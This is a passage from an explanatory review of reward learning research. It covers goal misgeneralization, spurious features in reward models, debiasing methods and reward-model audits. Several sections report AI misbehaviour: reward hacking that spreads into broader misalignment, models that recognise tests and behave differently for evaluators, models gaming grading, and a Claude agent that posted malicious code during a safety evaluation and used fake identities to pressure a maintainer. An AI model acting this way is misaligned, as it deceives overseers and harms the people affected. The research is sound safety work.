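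*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples may not be enough. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there can sacrifice the true one, and α is the share of such levels in training. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within ε of the best average reward and α ≤ ε, it may settle on the policy with the wrong goal. For example, if only 1% of levels are distinguishing, that policy is good enough for training that gets within 0.02 of the best average.

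Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the policy on levels chosen by an adversary instead of a fixed mix. The adversary selects levels with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps selecting levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the average loss is no longer limited to α. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective, minimax expected regret, is also within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of levels from the same environment.

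In experiments on three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal in two games until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods worked with far fewer of these levels. When the cheese usually lay in one corner, all of them worked at 1%. The strongest method, which combined an adversary that edits levels with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, remained robust at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

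Calculating the best possible reward in a level requires a solver written for that game. Without one, the methods used the highest reward the agent had earned in the level as an estimate. In Keys and Chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were too low, and the editing adversary did worse than standard training. The adversaries also had trouble finding levels that almost never occurred. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its edits created some.

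### Shortcuts in tool use

Language-model agents can similarly learn a wrong reason for an action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag resembling a web index label, and later added the same cue to mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the web-search rate was 40.1% with the web-index tag and 0.9% without it.

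They then varied how reliably an instruction to put the final answer inside tags appeared with factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points this cue added to the search rate on mathematics problems.

| Share of cued training examples that called for search | Harder mathematics | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
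| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut mostly disappears below about 80%. Yang and colleagues call this a threshold effect and leave open whether it holds for other cues and larger training runs. They tested one cue and trained once per setting, for only 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Even so, the agent kept the shortcut when one in five cued examples contradicted it, whereas counterexamples in only 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun. Part of the gap may be due to how much reward the agent loses by making the mistake. An agent that misses the coin gets no reward, but one that searches the web unnecessarily can ignore the result and still solve the problem. The trained model's accuracy on grade-school problems was only 1.4 points lower with the web-index tag than without it. The reward was almost the same for necessary and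 pointless searches, so counterexamples did little to change the agent's behavior.

The shortcut also depended on what the agent had learned to do. During training, the agent improved greatly at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics. Attaching cues that suggested computer code to the mathematics problems caused almost no unnecessary use of Python on the main set of factual questions. Moving those cues to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue mattered too.

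Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. The 39-point increase from the web-index tag fell to zero, and accuracy did not decline. If the designers want to avoid pointless searches, the original reward was incomplete, and this case falls between a faulty policy and a faulty reward. The fix also relies on a learned judge, which must not itself respond to the tag.

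### Why a wrong reward defeats the remedy

Minimax-regret training can only teach the goal that its reward expresses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels. A learned reward is especially likely to be wrong there if its training data came from ordinary levels, with the cheese in the corner, because that data contains few examples that separate the cheese from the corner.

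Suppose a learned reward gives 0.1 for reaching the cheese and 0.9 for reaching the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the total is 1 and the reward is correct. Suppose the adversary then moves the cheese, and the mouse has time to reach only one of the two. A policy that goes to the corner earns 0.9, the highest possible score, so its measured regret is 0 even though it never reaches the cheese. A policy that goes to the cheese earns 0.1 and has a measured regret of 0.8.

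The adversary therefore targets the good policy rather than the bad one. In ordinary training with 1% distinguishing levels, a policy that sought the cheese would lose an average of only 0.008 in learned reward, and might survive. Minimax-regret training would concentrate on the levels where that policy loses 0.8, and train it to go to the corner. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees that the policy pursues the learned reward, which is the wrong one.

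Extra training in situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy can help only if the reward is correct in those situations. Placing the coin randomly worked in CoinRun because the game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin wherever it was. If a learned reward function instead rewarded reaching the end wall, moving the coin would give the agent no reason to look for it.

### From a flawed reward to a flawed goal

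A broader claim about AI risk is that a system trained on a flawed reward adopts the flaw as its goal and pursues it when circumstances change. The robots that exploited their learned rewards fit this description. But as a general rule, the claim conflicts with CoinRun, where training on a correct reward did not produce the corresponding goal. If a policy can fail to learn the goal expressed by a correct reward, it can also fail to learn the one expressed by a flawed reward. It might ignore the flaw, as some policies ignored the planted bonuses, or it might learn something worse.

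Research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend, suggests that the effects can spread beyond the original flaw. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broader misalignment in language models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect in other environments. A reader of the follow-up commented that misalignment rates were low on all but one of the evaluations and that the error bars were fairly wide.

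*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides clearer evidence that hacking and misalignment go together. Misalignment rose when models began to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase. But when prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that learned to hack scored about the same on misalignment as models that never had. The flawed reward alone therefore did not determine whether models became misaligned. Teaching models through synthetic documents that hacking was acceptable did not give this protection, although they then said it was acceptable significantly more often. In the follow-up by Golechha and colleagues, however, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment rate.

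Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the risk of an AI takeover in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the risk within three years high, and put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

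Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training rewards a high score and not a real wish to help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then used fake identities to pressure the software's maintainer. Christiano also warned that systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If so, a policy might hide a wrong goal during tests designed to reveal it, and audits for hidden objectives have to overcome this problem.

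In this incident, an agent competently pursued success at its task by unacceptable means. The incident does not show whether the training reward would have favoured those means or whether the policy had generalized badly from a sound reward. Anthropic examined several other 2026 incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models and suggested that changes to the training environments were responsible. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes a more sceptical reading, in which such incidents reflect careless network security and testing.

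Carlsmith (2025) raises a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that AI systems may end up with strange motivations, but argues that such systems can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The reward-learning results are compatible with this argument, because relying on a spurious feature does no harm where the feature still correlates with good behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about whether a powerful system will meet situations in which its goal and the intended one call for different actions, and whether anyone could correct the system afterwards.

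Christiano's argument depends only on training often failing to produce the intended goal, whether or not the resulting goal matches the flawed reward. CoinRun and the feeding robot illustrate this failure on a small scale. His probabilities depend on much more, including his estimate of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, which experiments on spurious features cannot supply. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so these provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization occurs in practice. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

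## Methods for removing a spurious feature, and where its influence goes next

Designers must repair a misidentified reward before more varied training can help the policy. TRAIL repairs imitation discriminators with its constraining sets. For reward models that score language-model answers, developers can change the training data, the model's internal representation, the training loss or the finished model. Each approach has raised scores on tests of known biases, but a policy trained on the repaired reward may exploit a different spurious feature.

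### Changing the training data

Balancing removes or reweights comparisons until, for example, longer and shorter answers win equally often. The designers have to know the feature in advance, and they assume that the model learns to use it because of the imbalance in the labels. Balancing by length left the correlation between length and reward almost unchanged on one of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets.

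Counterfactual augmentation adds comparisons in which the spurious feature cannot predict the winner. A method called RRM does this by attaching answers to prompts they were not written for and marking them as losing to answers that were. The same answer wins with its own prompt and loses with others, so its length does not predict the result. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer written for another prompt always loses. Irrelevant answers are also easy to recognise, so a model may learn little from these pairs about the difference between a good answer and a slightly better one. The videos with mismatched instructions in Robometer's training data probably had the same weakness.

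In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five existing reward models with a procedure based on RRM. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface style is a poor guide to quality, rose by 4.2 percentage points from 52.5%. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers, including lengthened and shortened versions, raised the average by only 2.0 points and made one of the five models slightly worse.

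### Separating the representation

A reward model converts a prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and computes the reward from it. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits this embedding into a causal part and a non-causal part. The final layer computes the reward from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information that part can carry, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original embedding from both parts, which stops the model from discarding information. A second network learns to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make that network fail.

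To test CausalRM, the researchers planted a spurious feature by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30% of each kind had the phrase. Compared with training and testing on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. A policy trained on CausalRM's rewards also did better on mathematics problems like those in training, getting 74.0% right, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained on the standard model's rewards and 66.9% before RL.

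The method assumes that the split will put spurious features in the non-causal part, but the labels don't identify which features are spurious. The planted phrase predicts the labels, and the second network is meant to remove information that predicts the labels from the non-causal part. On its own, this would move the phrase into the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may explain more of the result than the split does. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split, lost 4.0 points in the same test. But a limit alone isn't reliable, since InfoRM's policy got only 48.0% of the mathematics answers right.

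*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a separation is possible in principle. If designers can measure the spurious attribute, they can recover the factors that are statistically independent of it, provided the other factors vary enough with the attribute. Independence is a strict condition. An answer's completeness usually varies with its length, so a method that kept only what is independent of length would discard some of what makes an answer good.

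Ng and colleagues use differences between labellers to separate causal features from spurious ones that nobody has identified. Suppose one labeller responds to accuracy and length and another to accuracy and tone. Accuracy is the only factor they share, so the method can recover it if the data vary enough and the rewards are linear in the factors. The proof requires that every labeller responds to all the factors that matter and that no spurious factor influences every labeller. If every labeller likes confident answers, the method can't distinguish confidence from a causal feature.

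### Changing the loss

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original comparisons but give less weight to those in which the current reward model seems to rely on surface features. Before training, simple rules create variants of each preferred answer with different formatting, wording or tone. During training, the method measures how much each variant changes the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. The sensitivity of a comparison is

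s = average change in the lead + μ × share of variants that reverse the preference,

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The comparison's weight in the loss is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s. If plain formatting cuts a lead from 1.2 to 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the comparison counts half as much as before. The method assumes that the rules change only the surface of an answer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes alter useful content.

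A 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and its accuracy on easy examples barely changed. The improvement is large, but 50% is no better than guessing in pairwise comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Accuracy on the hard part depended heavily on when the researchers calculated the weights. Calculating them once before training gave 38.5%, worse than using no weights. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers updated the weights more often. At the start, the reward model has not yet learned which features to rely on, so its sensitivity scores identify the wrong comparisons.

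Reweighting training pairs can't help when the spurious feature never varies independently of the intended one. In the worked example, every pair changed the weights on quality and length in the same ratio, so giving some pairs less influence leaves that ratio unchanged. DynaCF's variants would reveal the reliance on length, but the method uses them only to decide how much influence each pair gets. Adding the variants as training pairs, labelled as equally good, would provide the missing evidence that length alone doesn't make a response better.

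Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, change the loss in another way. They train a decoder to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from an answer, using four answers to each prompt from different sources. Whatever the four have in common should reflect the prompt, while padding and flattery should vary between them. If s is the decoder's error for an answer, the modified loss leads to a reward of

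standard reward − k × s,

so answers that reveal more about their prompts score higher. The strength of the adjustment is k.

Accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with the larger of two models. The decoder favoured an original answer over a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases but was close to chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it seems to measure relevance rather than quality. Relevance can also be misleading, because a refusal may reveal less about a dangerous request than an answer that complies with it. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer has a much larger error than the rejected one.

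### Editing a finished reward model

Null-space projection removes a feature from a trained reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues first collect embeddings of answers that differ mainly in the feature, such as verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. They subtract the average embedding of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. For a new answer with embedding h, they compute

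h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is the strength of the edit, usually 1. The product p · h measures how far the embedding extends in the direction p, and at α = 1 the edit removes that component completely. The reward model then scores h′ instead of h.

Suppose the final layer multiplies the embedding h by weights w, with w · p = 0.5. If p · h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, the edit lowers the long answer's reward by 2 and the short answer's by 0.5, so the long answer loses 1.5 of its lead. The edit also removes anything else that lies along p, so the method assumes that one direction carries the feature and little else.

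The edit worked well for length. Fein and colleagues built a length direction from 293 general-purpose prompts and tested it on 512 others, with 64 candidate answers to each. Across five reward models, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell in average magnitude from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-adjusted quality of the answers chosen as best improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

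The edit also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of option order in three. However, its strength had to be chosen carefully. In one test, the reward model chose whether an answer should be stated with low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers correlated its choice with whether it could identify the correct answer. The full edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confident wording had been partly justified, and the edit removed the justified part too.

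Two biases were hard to remove with this method. Fein and colleagues could not reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information. Sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models was also hard to remove, probably because it arises from several sources and depends on the prompt.

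BiasReducer edits the weights w instead of the embedding h. With a linear final layer, removing p from either has the same effect on the score. Liu and colleagues choose the edits differently, though. They prepare one for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. The ranking needs no preference labels. Combining the top-ranked edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, twice the gain from fine-tuning with RRM.

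A strong influence on rewards doesn't prove that an attribute is spurious, since a good reward model should also respond strongly to causal features. The largest average gain, 18.0 points, came on a test set that Liu and colleagues built from cases where style conflicts with human preference. Reducing the influence of style should help on that set, but it could lower accuracy where style and quality agree. Liu and colleagues also report that policies trained on an edited reward were less verbose and sycophantic, with comparable quality. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier failure with sycophancy, because a language model judged these policies' answers, while Fein and colleagues tested how the reward models responded to planted suggestions.

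### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, often by averaging them or taking the lowest. Fein and colleagues note that ensembles can moderate rewards in general but cannot single out and remove one spurious feature. They cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, with variances S and V. The average of M models then has an error variance of

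S + V / M.

Adding models shrinks the second term, as McKinney and colleagues' averaged networks illustrate, but leaves the first untouched.

Taking the lowest score doesn't remove a preference that all the models share either. If five reward models add 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per unit of length, an answer padded by 2 units gains 1.8 points on average and 1.4 points even from the model that rewards length least. The models also broadly agree about the padded answer, so a rule that discounts scores on which they disagree may not catch it.

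Models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share their spurious features. Training them on labels from people with different biases would make the errors less alike, but any bias common to all the labellers would remain.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with RL on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for length:

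reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each.

| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

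The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

RL without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting for one spurious feature redirects optimisation towards another that correlates with it. They attribute the changes to the length penalty discouraging hedging. Reward models already favour direct answers, so removing a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" avoids the penalty and can also raise the score.

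Confidence rose and accuracy fell in the experiment, but this does not establish that one caused the other. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence seems small next to a 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left out steps that helped the model recall facts. The researchers tested only one policy with one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ for other policies or reward models.

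Length is also connected with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. In the RL experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, although one might expect it to increase sycophancy by favoring shorter responses.

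### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy under the original learned reward with the best policy under the corrected one, at the same KL penalty. They measure the changes in true reward and in the average level of every spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
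|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen even when a correction removes only a spurious feature. In the worked example, removing length from the fitted reward of 0.1q + 0.9l leaves 0.1q, which ranks all answers correctly. But if quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 in the starting policy's answers, the correction reduces the gain in quality at β = 0.5 from 1.1 to 0.2. The original reward raised quality indirectly by raising length, and the corrected reward is too weak to compensate. Multiplying the corrected reward by ten would increase the gain to 2.0. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how a correction changes the scale of the reward. Rescaling would not help if the correction had removed something that matters to quality.

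The same correction has no effect on quality when the correlation is zero, and turns a loss of 0.34 into a gain of 0.2 when the correlation is −0.3. All three cases use the same reward and correction, and differ only in the starting policy.

### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the outcome

A typical correction estimates how much the learned reward relies on a feature and subtracts that amount. If φ is the feature's value and g is its coefficient in the best linear approximation of the reward on the audit distribution, the corrected reward is

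R̂ − g × φ.

On the audit distribution, the new coefficient for φ is exactly zero and the other features' coefficients are unchanged. Testing φ on the same data will therefore always show that the correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no other score computed on the audit distribution can fill the gap. Their proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated and equally variable in the audit data. The proof uses four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table shows the effect of the correction at β = 0.5.

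| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

Each change equals the negative of the correlation divided by β. On the audit data, the correction raises the learned reward's correlation with the true reward from 0.58 to 0.71 in all four cases, including the two in which quality falls. All four cases share the same audit data and reward functions, so any other score computed from them would also be the same. Even knowing the true reward of every audit answer would not reveal in which cases quality falls.

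The table uses a negative correlation between length and confidence, so that confidence rises, as it did in the RL experiment. The published proof uses a positive correlation, which makes confidence fall with length. The definition still counts this fall as a change in another spurious feature, so "substitution" includes some cases in which the policy relies less on both features, which a developer might welcome.

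The proof applies only when the audit data differ from the starting policy's answers, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If the audit answers come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can weight them by exp(reward / β) to estimate how the trained policy would behave. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

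A companion theorem states that measuring the true reward and the levels of all the spurious features on the behaviour of both optimised policies is enough to classify the outcome. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, the measurements are hard to obtain. Developers need a trustworthy substitute for the true reward, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, and a list of spurious features to measure. They can approximate the optimised policies with best-of-N selection or a short RL run.

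The choice of audit data can also change the correction, because the coefficient g depends on that data. In a simulation with a nonlinear reward, Lamparth and colleagues kept the starting policy fixed and shifted only the average value of the targeted feature in the audit data. The estimated coefficient changed from 1.0 to −1.4, and the correction went from lowering true reward by 0.10 to raising it by 0.14.

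### A published correction and a survey of 30 methods

Huang and colleagues' correction fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length and uses it to adjust each score. Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models. On a set of general-purpose prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

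Suppose answers to one prompt average 100 words and score 1, while answers to another average 300 words and score 3, and length has no effect on the score within either prompt. In the pooled data, reward appears to rise by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that amount removes the pooled trend, but it also makes a 250-word answer to the second prompt score 1 point higher than an equally good 350-word answer. RL and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, so this new penalty would push them toward shorter answers.

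On grade-school maths problems, all five corrected reward models favoured longer answers to the same prompt, four of them more strongly than before the correction. When the reward models selected the best of several answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. On the general-purpose prompts, length-adjusted quality fell for two models and rose for two others, although judging by the pooled correlation, the correction had appeared to work in every case.

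Fein and colleagues' projection method did better within prompts, although true reward fell for one of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. Five showed a decline in true reward in at least one setting, two of them in the new tests. Another twelve improved true reward after optimisation, but their papers did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen were not tested for their effect on true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 was tested for its effect on the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

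The evidence was therefore not enough to distinguish success from the other outcomes for any of the 30 methods in the survey. Some of the twelve with better true reward may still have been complete successes, and a contaminated success may be worth having if the improvement is large and the side effect is minor.

### Features outside the list

Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a policy could pass all three checks and still produce more invented citations or more emojis. Correcting several features at once does not remove this problem, because optimisation can still shift to a feature that was not corrected.

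The measurements also compare averages. If a correction made half of the answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, average confidence would not change. Lamparth and colleagues consider this a limited problem for length, confidence and sycophancy, because the known biases mostly affect averages.

The classification may treat partly informative features, such as length, as relevant instead of spurious. A correction for confidence that made answers much longer might then count as a success with no substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method will miss some substitutions for this reason.

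Developers often discover and correct biases one at a time, after training. If they do not measure other features, correcting one bias can create another that they later have to remove.

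## How to audit a learned reward

Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, is easy to compute but can miss a spurious feature that is present throughout the data source. It also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some errors do far more damage than others once a policy trains on the reward.

### Which errors matter to a policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, the family of RL algorithms that most developers use for language models. In the simplest case they consider, training raises an answer's logit (the internal score that determines its probability) at the rate

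probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a true reward of 0.5, an excellent one has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, so the mediocre answer's logit at first grows about twelve times as fast. If a learned reward wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, the average would be 0.01 and only the excellent answer's logit would grow. An accuracy test would penalize the reward model for this error, although the error helps the policy.

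Shang and colleagues proved that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also proved that, for a fixed training time, wrong rewards hardly matter for answers the starting policy almost never gives. How rare an answer must be for this guarantee to cover it grows exponentially with training time, so errors on rare answers become more dangerous in long runs. This result is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' proof that a rare bad answer can become common, because their proof concerns the best possible policy under the learned reward, not a policy trained for a fixed time.

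The same researchers designed versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public benchmark for reward models, accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-N selection. But results after RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, so no single accuracy figure can rank reward models for every policy.

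### Measuring the effect of one attribute

A counterfactual test changes one attribute of an answer and records the change in reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength towards an attribute as

average of (reward with the attribute − reward without it),

taken over many prompts and pairs of answers. A judge, which stands in for the true reward, compares the same pairs. Its win rate is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. The attribute is a bias if the reward model's average difference is above 0 and the judge's win rate is below 0.5.

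*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why simply comparing the average reward of existing answers with and without an attribute fails to isolate that attribute's effect. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typing errors, the comparison mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of the errors. It could show a large effect of sentiment even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

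Auditors usually ask a language model to change one feature of each answer, but the rewrite changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever change it is asked to make. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the answer a second time to reverse the intended change, then compare the two rewrites, since both include the model's incidental edits. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 to the reward and typing errors subtract 0.5. Rewriting a negative answer with typing errors to be positive would also correct the errors and raise the reward by 1.5, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of sentiment, which is 1.

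| Original answer | Reward of original | After one rewrite | After rewriting back | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with errors | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Negative, with errors | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

A single rewrite gives an estimate that is too low for positive originals and too high for negative ones. The two errors would cancel if the data contained equal numbers of each, but real datasets are seldom balanced this way.

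Rewriting twice gives the correct average effect if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first condition would fail if a rewriter lengthened answers to make them helpful and shortened them to make them unhelpful. Part of the measured effect of helpfulness would then be an effect of length. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

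Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy define each pair as two rewrites, but to save money they use the original answer as the version without the attribute. This exposes their comparisons to the problem in the table. They reduce it by asking for minimal edits and by using rewriters from three companies, whose unintended changes should differ. GPT-5 mini, one of the three rewriters, also graded the pairs and gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended attribute, though some of the rewrites were its own. Unintended changes that all three rewriters tend to make, such as correcting errors, could still affect the result.

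The shortcut also assumes that few original answers already have the attribute. Most of the 17 attributes that reached the final test were in fewer than 10% of the originals. One, using long paragraphs in lists of TikTok ideas, was in 30% of the originals and only 77% of the rewrites. Many pairs therefore did not differ in the attribute, so its measured strength is probably too low.

The choice of judge can also distort the audit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expected any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge to give similar results. But a judge that shares the reward model's bias will prefer responses with the attribute more than half the time, so the definition won't count the attribute as a bias. Flattery is a likely case, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Conversely, a judge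 biased against a harmless attribute could flag it. A possible example is the suggestion that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory should speak to a mental health professional, since readers may disagree about whether that makes an answer worse.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A counterfactual test requires an attribute to test, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for candidates. They applied their method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the *RewardBench 2* ranking at the time. They searched 20 topics separately because a reward model's preferences can depend on the prompt. In a preliminary check of seven kinds of formatting, the model favoured only bold type on a broad mixture of prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides.

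For each topic, the search runs as follows:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to one prompt and suggests features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for faults instead of virtues, and they don't tell it that the aim is to find biases. After merging similar suggestions, the search keeps 64.
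2. **Score.** A rewriter adds each feature to a batch of answers. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with those the reward model favours least, and then up to 30% of the rest, starting with those the judge likes most.
3. **Select.** The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high bias strength and low judge win rate. It prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
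4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search scores and selects again. The main runs had five rounds of scoring.
5. **Validate.** The researchers test the final ten on new prompts with all three rewriters. They keep a candidate only if both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike are statistically significant after a correction for the number of candidates. They then remove duplicates and anything that people would not consider undesirable.

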